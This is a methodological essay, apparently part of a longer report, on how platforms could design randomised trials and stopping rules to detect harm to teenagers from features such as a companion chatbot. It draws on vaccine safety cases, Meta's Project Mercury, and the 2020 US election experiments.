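If the chatbot shortens teenagers' sleep by 0.2 hours a night, and each lost hour raises the average PHQ-8 score by 1 point, the harm through sleep is 0.2 points. The chatbot might also add 0.3 points by replacing time with friends. The total harm would then be 0.5 points, and a trial that measured only sleep would miss more than half of it.

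The company also needs to know how much sleep affects mood. Teenagers who sleep an hour less might score 2 points higher on a survey of low mood, but partly because low mood keeps them awake. Reports of bad experiences raise a similar problem. Lubin and colleagues cite research in which people's reported experiences predict their later health. This makes the reports useful warnings, but a feature that changes them may not change health by a matching amount.

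Platforms are unusually well placed to check a surrogate because they run so many experiments. A company could take 40 long experiments and compare each feature's effect on sleep after two weeks with its effect on mood after six months. If the features that reduced sleep the most consistently harmed mood the most, sleep would be a reasonable early measure for similar features. It might still fail for a new kind of product, since 40 experiments on video feeds would be weak evidence about companion chatbots.

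An outcome that can be measured quickly can be enough to justify stopping a trial, even if it is not enough to show that a feature is safe. If the chatbot reduces teenagers' sleep by half an hour a night, the company should stop the trial without waiting to see whether they become depressed. If their sleep doesn't change, the company should keep measuring their mood.

### Showing that a feature is no worse

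Platforms could apply the "do no harm" principle that Lubin and Gilbert propose by using measures of health as guardrail metrics, but they would have to decide what counts as passing. Usually, a feature passes if the test finds no significant harm. Alcain and colleagues point out that this rule makes it easier for a feature to pass when the test is small.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the feature. The company first chooses a margin *M*, the amount of worsening it wants to rule out. The feature passes only if

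*d* + 1.96 × *SE* < *M*

where *d* is the measured worsening and *SE* is its standard error. The left side is the upper end of the ordinary 95% confidence interval. A feature whose true harm equals the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing.

The next table uses a margin of 0.3 points on the PHQ-8 and a standard deviation of 5 points. It applies if the company checks the results only once. A company that checks them repeatedly needs the wider intervals of a sequential test.

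| Teenagers in each group | Measured rise in score | 95% interval | Significant harm? | Passes the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | −0.34 to 0.54 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | Yes | No |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 teenagers in each group, the usual rule would approve the chatbot even though the data are consistent with a rise of half a point. The non-inferiority rule would require a larger trial. With 40,000 in each group, the data show that the chatbot almost certainly makes mood slightly worse, but it passes the non-inferiority rule because the company decided in advance to tolerate that much harm. The later salmeterol trials also used a non-inferiority rule, with a margin that allowed any increase in serious asthma events short of a doubling.

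A company that chooses its margin only by what its trial can detect might approve a feature that does a great deal of harm, even if the margin is only 0.3 points. Suppose the average score is 6, the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and 10 is the threshold for probable depression. A rise of 0.3 would push another 1.8% of teenagers over the threshold, or about 180,000 of the app's 10 million. That rise is also about 70% of the effect, in standard deviations, that Braghieri and colleagues estimated for Facebook's arrival at US colleges.

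Small harms can also accumulate across releases. Ten features that each raised the average score by 0.1 points could all pass, but together they would raise it by a full point if their effects added up. To detect this, the company would need a holdout group that received none of the ten.

Guardrails that protect only engagement can work against safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports the testimony of George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team. Instagram had an opt-in tool that prompted users to take a 10-minute break after a long session. About two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users used the app's tools against excessive use. Volichenko told a jury that Instagram considered turning the break reminder on by default but refused because doing so would hurt its core metrics.

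A break reminder is supposed to reduce time on the app, so a guardrail metric that flags drops in time spent would register the intended effect as harm. The testimony does not establish that the reminder would have improved teenagers' mental health. Instagram could have found out by turning it on for a random half of them, then comparing sleep and mood between the two halves.

### Project Mercury

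In a project called Mercury, Meta studied whether people felt better without Facebook. The project became widely known in November 2025 through a court filing on behalf of US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the research began in 2019 and covered polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social interactions.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that in 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others). The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) adds that the project also covered deactivating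 Instagram, but the reported results are for Facebook.

In their filing, the school districts allege that Meta hid this evidence, calling off further work instead of publishing and internally blaming the results on the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that staying silent would resemble tobacco companies' behaviour over cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

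Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said that Mercury was a staged project whose pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome the effect of such beliefs, and that Meta ended the study because the pilot failed to do so.

Both sides therefore accept that people reported feeling better, but they disagree about why, and about why Meta stopped. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, and Meta asked the court to strike them. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that other documents, unredacted in October 2026, describe Meta rejecting internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. This makes the school districts' account of Mercury more plausible but does not prove it. Law360's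 *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst gave another reason for secrecy in August 2026, telling a Tennessee jury that outsiders would misinterpret the company's user research.

### Expectations and blinding

Stone's scientific objection is serious. In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so their hopes and fears should affect both groups equally. But people who give up Facebook know they have. If they have read that Facebook causes depression, they may feel better because they expect to, or say they do because they think the researchers want to hear it.

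Expectations can produce a convincing result even if Facebook has no effect. If half of the people who quit score themselves 0.4 points lower on the PHQ-8 only because they expect to benefit, their group's average would fall by 0.2 points. With 100,000 people in each group, the z-score would be about 9. Random assignment cannot remove this bias, because the expectation comes from people knowing which group they are in.

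But the objection does not rule out harm from Facebook. People who believe that milk upsets their stomach often feel better without it, and many of them are right. Similarly, the people who thought Facebook was bad for them may have been the ones it harmed, so an improvement confined to that group would fit either explanation.

Other studies of quitting social media have the same weakness. Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in 2018 in which people reported greater life satisfaction and more time with their families, but they knew they had left Facebook, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. NYU's CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for a global trial of reducing social media use, after pilots with 894 people in three countries. A trial across many countries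 could help show whether expectations account for the benefit if it also asked participants what they expected. If they do, the benefit should be smaller where people think well of social media.

A platform can often avoid the problem by making a change that users are unlikely to notice. Meta could have shown fewer posts that invite social comparison to a random half of users, without telling anyone which half they were in, and surveyed both halves about their mood. OpenAI's A/B tests probably avoided it too, because ordinary users would not have known which version of GPT-4o was new. But OpenAI asked users whether they liked the answers, and it also needed to know how the answers affected them.

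Teenagers will know whether they have the companion chatbot. The company could still give two groups versions that differ only in how much they flatter the user, and keep both groups unaware of the difference. This would measure the harm from flattery but not the harm from having a chatbot at all. To measure the second harm, the company would need a control group without a chatbot. It should then give more weight to outcomes that depend less on what teenagers believe about chatbots, such as recorded use of the app at night and hospital admissions for self-harm.

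## How many users and how much time are needed to detect harm

Hospital admissions for self-harm depend little on what teenagers believe about chatbots, but they are rare, so a trial needs a very large number of users to detect a change in them. Detecting a change in average mood takes far fewer users, if enough of them answer a survey. The company can calculate how many users each measure requires before it gives anyone the companion feature.

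### Sample sizes for rates and averages

For an event that either happens to a user or doesn't, the standard formula is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *n* is the number of users in each group, *p*₀ is the rate without the feature and *p*₁ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the two error rates. The usual two-sided 5% threshold is 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of results to pass it, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.

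Serious events happen to 1 teenager in 10,000 each month, so *p*₀ is 0.0001. If the chatbot raises the rate by 20%, *p*₁ is 0.00012. The term in square brackets is then about 0.00022, the squared difference is 0.0000000004, and *n* is about 4.3 million per group. A one-month trial would therefore need 8.6 million of the app's 10 million teenagers. Detecting a 10% rise in a one-month trial would take over 16 million teenagers in each group, more than the app has.

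For an average, such as a PHQ-8 score, the formula is simpler:

*n* = 15.7/*d*²

The change *d* is measured in standard deviations, and 15.7 is twice 7.85 because both groups contribute random error. The table gives the number of teenagers who would have to answer, and the number the company would have to invite if 2% of those invited replied. The standard deviation is again assumed to be 5 points.

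| Change in score | Change in PHQ-8 points | Answers needed per group | Invitations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.085 SD | 0.43 | 2,200 | 110,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.25 | 6,300 | 310,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.10 | 39,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.01 SD | 0.05 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

The first row shows the effect size that Braghieri and colleagues estimated for Facebook's arrival at US colleges. A single feature would probably have a smaller effect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that changes to how a feed ranks posts typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

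In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who received a major ranking change with users held out from it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If half of those people were in each group, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, so the change probably had little effect on the average user's well-being. Answers to narrower questions change more readily. Instagram found that hiding "like" counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, although it had no measurable effect on well-being.

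With a 2% response rate, the company should worry more about who replies than about random error. Suppose a fifth of teenagers have low mood and average 13 on the PHQ-8, while the rest average 4.25. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood but lowers the response rate among those with low mood from 2% to 1.9%. The average score in the chatbot group would appear 0.07 points lower than in the control group. That bias could hide most of a real 0.1-point harm, and sending more invitations would not reduce it.

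The company could spend the same money on surveying a smaller sample and getting a higher share of it to reply. It could also survey the same teenagers before the trial. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first score removes 36% of the variance, so 25,000 answers per group would give the same precision as 39,000 without the adjustment.

### What each stage of a rollout could detect

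The rate formula can also be solved for the smallest rise in serious events that a given ramp would detect. The last column of the next table gives that rise as the number of extra events a month if all 10 million teenagers had the chatbot.

| Test, with equal groups | Events expected in the control group | Minimum detectable rise | Extra events a month at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ramp for a month | 10 | 170% | 1,700 |
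| Uber's five-day schedule | 25 | 96% | 960 |
| 50% ramp for a week | 117 | 40% | 400 |
| 50% ramp for a month | 500 | 19% | 190 |
| 50% ramp for three months | 1,500 | 10% | 100 |

These figures assume a 30-day month, complete records of events, a single analysis of the results, and a harm that starts on the first day and stays the same size. They also assume that teenagers' outcomes are independent, and they use a bell-curve approximation that is rough when only 10 events are expected.

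A 1% ramp is therefore almost useless for detecting an increase in serious events. If the chatbot raised their rate by a fifth, a month at 1% would have about a 6% chance of detecting the increase, barely more than the chance of a false alarm if the chatbot did no harm.

For a harm of constant size, statistical power depends on the number of events. The five-month trial with 1 million teenagers in each group and a one-month trial with 5 million in each would both produce 500 events in the control group, so both could detect a rise of about 19%. The longer trial would expose a fifth as many teenagers and could also reveal a harm that begins in the third month.

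These estimates assume that the teenagers who have the chatbot use it. Xu and colleagues report that 60% of LinkedIn's experiments affected fewer than 10% of active users. If only one teenager in ten opened the chatbot, and only those teenagers were at risk, a month with the rollout at 50% could detect only a rise of at least 185% among them, because the other nine-tenths would dilute the effect. The company could lower this threshold to about 64% by showing both groups the same button and comparing only those who tap it. Teenagers in the control group who tapped it would see a message that the feature was not available yet.

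Smaller companies can detect only much larger rises in harm. In a month at 50%, an app with 10 million users, 1 million of them teenagers, could detect only a rise of about 64% or more. Lubin and Gilbert suggest that platforms of that size should only have to collect data on structural harm, and that enforceable assessments should be quarterly from 50 million users and monthly from 100 million. This seems sensible, though a month is too short to assess rare events. A three-month test on an app with 50 million users could detect a rise of 15%, while a one-month test on an app twice the size could detect a rise of 19%. The larger platform should report every month but accumulate evidence over a longer period.

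### When a trial finds no cases

Some harms rarely happen without the product. Suppose that in a month the chatbot tells none of the 100,000 teenagers in a 1% ramp to stop taking prescribed medicine. If the true monthly rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the data are consistent with any rate up to about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Here, the true rate could be as high as about 3 cases per 100,000 teenagers a month, or 300 cases a month after full release.

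Vaccine makers learned this from RotaShield, which protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, about 7,000 infants received the vaccine in studies before its approval in August 1998. Even if none of them had a particular side effect, its true rate could have been as high as 4 in 10,000.

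Some infants given RotaShield then developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. CDC recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July 1999, after 15 reported cases (*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*). It later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. A risk that small would have produced about one extra case on average among the 7,000 infants in the earlier studies, and quite possibly none.

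There was a hint of this risk in earlier trials. Across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, there were 5 cases of the obstruction among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 who received a placebo. But even if the vaccines had been harmless, there was about a 39% chance that at least five of the six cases would occur in the vaccinated group, because it was larger. Investigators looked into the cases and found no link. The manufacturer listed the obstruction as a possible side effect, and doctors could report later cases to a national system.

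Researchers made the trials of later rotavirus vaccines much larger to look for this obstruction, according to CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia. The trial of one such vaccine, RotaTeq, involved 71,725 infants and found no significant increase in risk. But NEJM Journal Watch reports that after approval, surveillance in several countries found 1 to 6 extra cases for every 100,000 infants who received RotaTeq or its competitor Rotarix. About half the infants in the RotaTeq trial received the vaccine, so a risk of that size would have caused between zero and two extra cases among them. The trial was large enough to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but not one several times smaller.

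A platform can run far larger trials than these. With 5 million teenagers in each group and no cases of a new harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its monthly rate at 6 in 10 million. But a platform may lack the evidence from timing that vaccine investigators had. The risk of obstruction rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose of RotaShield and returned to normal within three weeks of any dose, so the timing of the cases pointed to the vaccine. Harm from months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not show such a clear pattern.

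### Effects that change over time

The size of an effect can change as users get used to a feature. Teenagers may spend hours with the chatbot in the first week because it is new, then lose interest, in which case a short test exaggerates the lasting effect. A short test underestimates the effect if teenagers slowly form a habit, or if harm accumulates even when use stays constant, as when a little lost sleep every night leads to exhaustion.

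*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Experiments at these companies typically last three days to three months. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size.

If the chatbot's effect on mood built up at the same speed, with the gap between the current effect and its full size halving each month, early surveys would need very large samples. The table shows how many answers each group would need to provide to detect a harm that will eventually reach 0.02 standard deviations.

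| Time of survey | Share of the final effect | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15% | 1.8 million |
| 2 weeks | 28% | 510,000 |
| 1 month | 50% | 157,000 |
| 3 months | 88% | 51,000 |
| 6 months | 98% | 40,000 |

Measuring harm after three months instead of one week would reduce the required sample by a factor of more than 30. Waiting longer would help little unless the harm developed more slowly than daily use does. Nobody has established how quickly a companion chatbot affects mood, so a trial should survey teenagers several times.

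An effect can also change direction. Facebook once tested sending people only the few notifications it expected them to find most relevant. People were more satisfied, but at first they visited less often. A post reproduced in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) says the company kept the experiment running for a year, during which usage slowly recovered and then rose above that of people who received the normal number of notifications. A test of a few weeks would have made the change look like a trade-off between satisfaction and use, and a company that cared most about use would have abandoned it.

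Sigerson and colleagues describe two similar cases:

- Facebook removed several checks on the quality of posts for a random group of users, with the largest effect coming from the checks on clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and overtook that of a holdout within three months.

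Reversals like these seem to be uncommon. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the published examples probably make reversals look more common than they are, because surprising results get more attention.

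This is weaker reassurance about harm than it may seem, because the evidence is mostly about use and revenue, and two months is a short time for depression to develop. Companies also tend to end tests of obviously bad features early, so they have little long-run data on the features most likely to hurt people. Even when an effect does not reverse, its size can change a great deal. When the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

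During a six-month trial, the company will probably update the chatbot several times, so the result will be an average across versions, and the current one could be better or worse than that. The company could keep one version unchanged for the trial, but only if it could still fix dangerous faults. But a one-week test might miss a teenager who visits once a month.

### Harm to a small group

A feature's average effect can be close to zero because it does little to anyone, or because it badly affects only a few people. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but not to someone with an eating disorder.

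An average harm of 0.02 standard deviations across all teenagers could come from a harm of 0.2 standard deviations, or one point on the PHQ-8, in a tenth of them. If the company knew who was in that tenth, it would need about 390 answers per group from them, compared with 39,000 per group from teenagers in general.

The same is true of serious events. Suppose the tenth of teenagers who had low mood before the trial account for half of all serious events, and the chatbot raises the rate by a fifth only among them. The overall rate would rise by 10%, and detecting that in a month would take over 16 million teenagers per group. A one-month trial restricted to teenagers with low mood would need about 860,000 per group. The app has only 1 million such teenagers, or 500,000 per group, but two months of data would be enough.

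The company can make sure it hears from such groups by oversampling them, which means inviting more of them than their share of the population. If half of the answers came from the vulnerable tenth, the company would have to give each of those answers less weight when calculating the average for all teenagers, and it would need about 64% more answers in total to estimate that average as precisely as before. This increase is reasonable, since the vulnerable tenth would contribute more than eight times as many answers.

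Besides the heaviest users, Lubin and colleagues recommend oversampling groups that earlier research suggests are at higher risk, including LGBTQ users and users of colour. They also mention that a particular court case might require oversampling neurodivergent young people. These people are hard to find because a platform often doesn't know who they are, and many would not want it to. A voluntary survey before the trial could identify some of them, but people who decline to answer would be missing from the results.

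Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge that calculating power for at-risk groups is a harder problem and that many relevant groups will not be measurable. For small groups that the platform can identify, they suggest a statistical model that borrows information from similar users. Such a model gives steadier estimates by pulling each small group's estimate towards those of the other groups. If the chatbot harms only one group, the model may therefore understate that harm.

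### The cost of testing many groups

If a company doesn't know who is vulnerable and tests every group it can define, each extra group adds to the risk of a false alarm, just as each extra measure of harm does. With 20 separate groups, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, to 0.25%. Each group would then need about 1.9 times as many users to keep 80% power. If the groups were equal in size, the whole trial would need about 38 times as many users as a single test of everyone to detect an effect of the same size.

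Platforms can define thousands of groups by combining age, sex, country and habits. Most of these groups overlap. For example, a 13-year-old girl who uses the app at night belongs to at least three. *ATHOS* (2026) develops tests for overlapping groups in randomised trials. A significant result shows that the treatment changed the outcome for someone in the group, but not that the group did worse on average. If the chatbot helped half of a group and harmed the other half equally, the average would stay the same. A significant result would give the company a reason to look more closely, but the company would need further analysis to find out who was harmed.

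The company should name a few groups in advance, with a reason for each, and give them most of the false alarm budget. It could also examine thousands of other groups, but should treat any harm it finds there as a reason to run another trial.

### Stopping rules for mixed populations

Stopping boundaries, like averages, can miss harm to a minority of users. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial of 2,000 people with one interim look halfway through, using O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. The treatment harmed a minority of participants and had no effect on the rest. When the minority was 10% of participants, the trial stopped less than 20% of the time, even if the treatment made their outcome worse by one standard deviation.

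At the halfway point, each group had 500 people. The harm averaged 0.1 standard deviations across all of them, which gives an expected z-score of about 1.6, below the stopping boundary of 2.37. Among the 50 harmed people in each group, the expected z-score would have been 5, so the test would almost certainly have stopped the trial if the researchers had known which people to include.

Adam and colleagues' method, CLASH, tries to work this out from the data in two steps:

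1. A machine learning model estimates, from characteristics such as age and region, the probability that the treatment harms each participant. It leaves out that person's own result when it does so. Otherwise, people who did badly by chance would look as if the treatment had harmed them.
2. An ordinary stopping test then gives each person a weight equal to that probability, so people the treatment probably harms count most.

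Adam and colleagues tried CLASH on data from a technology company's test of a software update with 500,000 users. The update made results much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three, and better in two. With checks after every 20,000 users, the ordinary test would have stopped the experiment at 60,000 users and CLASH at 40,000. An ideal test, which considered only the worst-affected region, would also have stopped at 40,000. When they shuffled the data 1,000 times, CLASH stopped at the same check as the ideal test in 63% of cases.

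This is encouraging for large platforms, but CLASH can find a harmed group only if the data include a characteristic that distinguishes it, as region did in the software test. If the chatbot harms lonely teenagers and the company has no measure of loneliness, CLASH will do little better than an ordinary test. It also performed poorly in small samples and with hundreds of characteristics. With only 100 serious events a month in each group, there might be too little information to learn who was at risk, so PHQ-8 scores would probably be a better outcome to use with CLASH.

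CLASH works with planned interim checks or a test that allows continuous monitoring, but its guarantees hold only for large samples. *GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026) presents a test that researchers can check at any time after a minimum number of users. The test uses data from earlier participants to predict whether the treatment will help or harm each new one, then checks whether those predictions are right more often than chance would explain. A significant result means that at least one group responds to the treatment, even if the average effect across all users is zero. That response could be a benefit, so a company would still have to establish that someone had been harmed before treating the result as an alarm.

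Once a trial has found a harmed group, researchers can stop it for that group alone. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) describes a medical design in which researchers can, at each interim analysis, end the trial for one group of patients and continue it for the rest. Adam and colleagues suggest that a mild harm, such as an app that opens slowly, might justify stopping only for those affected, while a risk of death might justify stopping for everyone. If one group leaves early, the final estimate for the whole population needs extra weights to correct for its absence.

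For the companion feature, this choice depends on whether the app can recognise the people at risk. If the harm is confined to 13- and 14-year-olds, the company can turn off the chatbot for them and continue the trial with older teenagers, as long as it knows users' ages. If only lonely teenagers are harmed, the company would have to keep surveying all teenagers about loneliness, and some would become lonely between surveys, so turning off the chatbot for every teenager would be safer.

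## When one user's exposure affects another

Turning off the chatbot for 13- and 14-year-olds might not fully protect them, because their older friends would still have it and might reply to messages less often or repeat its advice at school. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

Most drug trials can ignore interference, because one patient's blood pressure pill doesn't affect other patients. Vaccine trials are an exception, since a vaccinated child is less likely to infect an unvaccinated one. Trials on social platforms have the same problem, because users in the control group see what treated users post, and friends copy each other's habits. If half a class starts talking to a chatbot at midnight, staying up late may start to seem normal to the other half.

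These indirect effects can be larger than the direct ones. In 2010, an experiment on 61 million Facebook users tested a message that encouraged people to vote in the US congressional elections. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because of its effect on their friends. More than 80% of the extra votes therefore came through friends, and a simple comparison of users who did and did not get the message would have missed these votes. The influence passed only between close friends.

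### How spillover can halve the measured harm

Suppose teenagers' average PHQ-8 score is 6 when nobody has the companion chatbot. Having the chatbot adds 0.2 points to a teenager's score. The score also rises in proportion to the share of the teenager's friends who have it, by another 0.2 points if they all do.

| Share of friends with the chatbot | Average score without it | Average score with it | Difference |
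|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Half | 6.1 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| All | 6.2 | 6.4 | 0.2 |

In a 50% ramp, about half of each teenager's friends have the chatbot, whichever group the teenager is in. The treatment group averages 6.3 and the control group 6.1, so the company measures a harm of 0.2 points. But releasing the chatbot to everyone would raise the average by 0.4 points, from 6.0 to 6.4. The trial misses half of the harm because that half comes through friends and affects both groups equally.

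A larger trial would not help. Even with 40,000 teenagers in each group, the chatbot would pass the 0.3-point non-inferiority margin, although its full release would do more harm than the margin allows. Comparing one ramp with another would not help either, because the difference is 0.2 in every row. The only clue would be a rise of about 0.1 points in the control group's average between a 1% ramp and a 50% ramp, which a company could easily blame on school exams.

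Spillover can reverse a result. Suppose that having the chatbot lowers a teenager's score by 0.1 points, but being surrounded by friends who prefer a chatbot to conversation raises it by 0.3. The trial would show a benefit of 0.1 points, but full release would cause a net harm of 0.2 points. Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit by leaving the control group worse off. If the chatbot refers distressed teenagers to a helpline with few staff, those in the treatment group may take places that the control group would otherwise have had. That advantage would disappear once everyone had the chatbot.

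### Changing one person's feed or everyone's

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives separate definitions for these two effects. Applied to the chatbot, they are:

effect of changing one person = *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)

effect of changing everyone = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)

*Y* is a teenager's score. The first number in brackets is 1 if that teenager has the chatbot, and the second is 1 if everyone else has it. In the example above, the first effect is 6.2 − 6.0 = 0.2 points, and the second is 6.4 − 6.0 = 0.4 points. Felton averages each effect over the population.

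Felton uses the distinction in a dispute over whether social media caused the decline in American teenagers' mental health since about 2012. Sceptics point to trials in which people who quit social media felt only slightly better. Felton replies that these trials don't test the disputed claim, which is about a whole generation joining social media and using it for years. In the trials, researchers typically ask people who have used social media for years to quit for one to three weeks while their friends carry on as before. Felton compares this to asking one person to stop smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers.

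Someone who quits alone could still suffer in several ways:

- Friends may show them posts, so they keep comparing themselves with others.
- If social media makes those friends anxious or depressed, their mood can spread.
- Friends who socialise mostly online may leave them isolated.
- News outlets may publish more negative stories because people share them more, and this would affect even a school where every pupil had quit.

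Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, make a broader argument with the example of a power grid. Suppose engineers want to know whether high demand causes blackouts, and raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, so there is no blackout. If they raise demand at enough substations, the entire grid fails, including the control group. Neither experiment finds a difference between the groups, so both would wrongly suggest that demand does not cause blackouts.

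The grid also illustrates hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history. Reducing demand at a few substations after a blackout will not restore their power. Similarly, people who stop using the language app Duolingo for a week will remain almost as fluent as before, even if the app taught them everything they know. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that trials which randomise individuals can give the wrong size for a society-wide effect, and possibly the wrong direction, and that no simple correction afterwards can fix this.

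### The Meta election experiments

Much of this criticism concerns experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises their designs and results. The participants were adults who accepted an invitation, usually one at the top of their feed. In one experiment, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

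| Change for the treatment group | Length | What changed | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithm | 3 months | Less time on the apps, more political and untrustworthy content | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | Less political news, fewer untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 3 months | Less uncivil content, slightly more from the other side | No measurable change |
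| Facebook or Instagram account deactivated | 6 weeks | No use of that app | A possible shift in votes |

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment, which covered Facebook and Instagram. The chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but had no significant effect on political knowledge or key attitudes.

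The third experiment shows most clearly how much Meta changed what users saw. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For the treatment group, Facebook lowered the ranking of every post from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. On a typical day, 143 of the 267 posts that a control user saw came from like-minded sources, compared with 92 of 255 for a treated user. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They also adopted a stopping rule from clinical trials, under which they would have ended the intervention before the election if it had affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

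The deactivation experiment involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that leaving Facebook shifted votes by an estimated 2.6%, which was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. A shift that size could decide a close election, so an experiment with almost 20,000 people can be too small to detect an effect that matters to a country.

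Leaving the apps also improved people's mood slightly, by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*).

Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, and the treatment group in the like-minded experiment was about one in 20,000 of them, so spillover to the control group must have been tiny. But nearly all of the treated users' friends still had the ordinary feed, so the experiment could not measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed. According to Iyer, the researchers on the chronological feed experiment acknowledged the same limitation, since their participants still saw posts by friends who had the algorithmic feed.

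### When the control feed changes during a trial

Another problem with the chronological feed experiment was that the control group's feed changed while it was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed, which the control group was getting, during the experiment. Meta called these changes "break-glass" measures and meant them to limit false claims of voter fraud.

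Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using another set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that began on election day, 3 November, when 51 of the experiment's 91 days remained. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and affected only the algorithmic feed, the usual algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and false claims may have become more common after the election.

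Guess and colleagues responded in a letter to *Science*, which had published their study. They had warned in the study that the results might have been different with another ranking system. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes.

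The warning in the original paper is a reasonable defence of the experiment, which did compare two randomly assigned groups. The experiment's results describe the feeds people had that autumn, but are weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook uses in normal times. The criticism applies more to the findings about untrustworthy content than to those about polarisation, since nobody has shown that the emergency changes hid an effect on attitudes.

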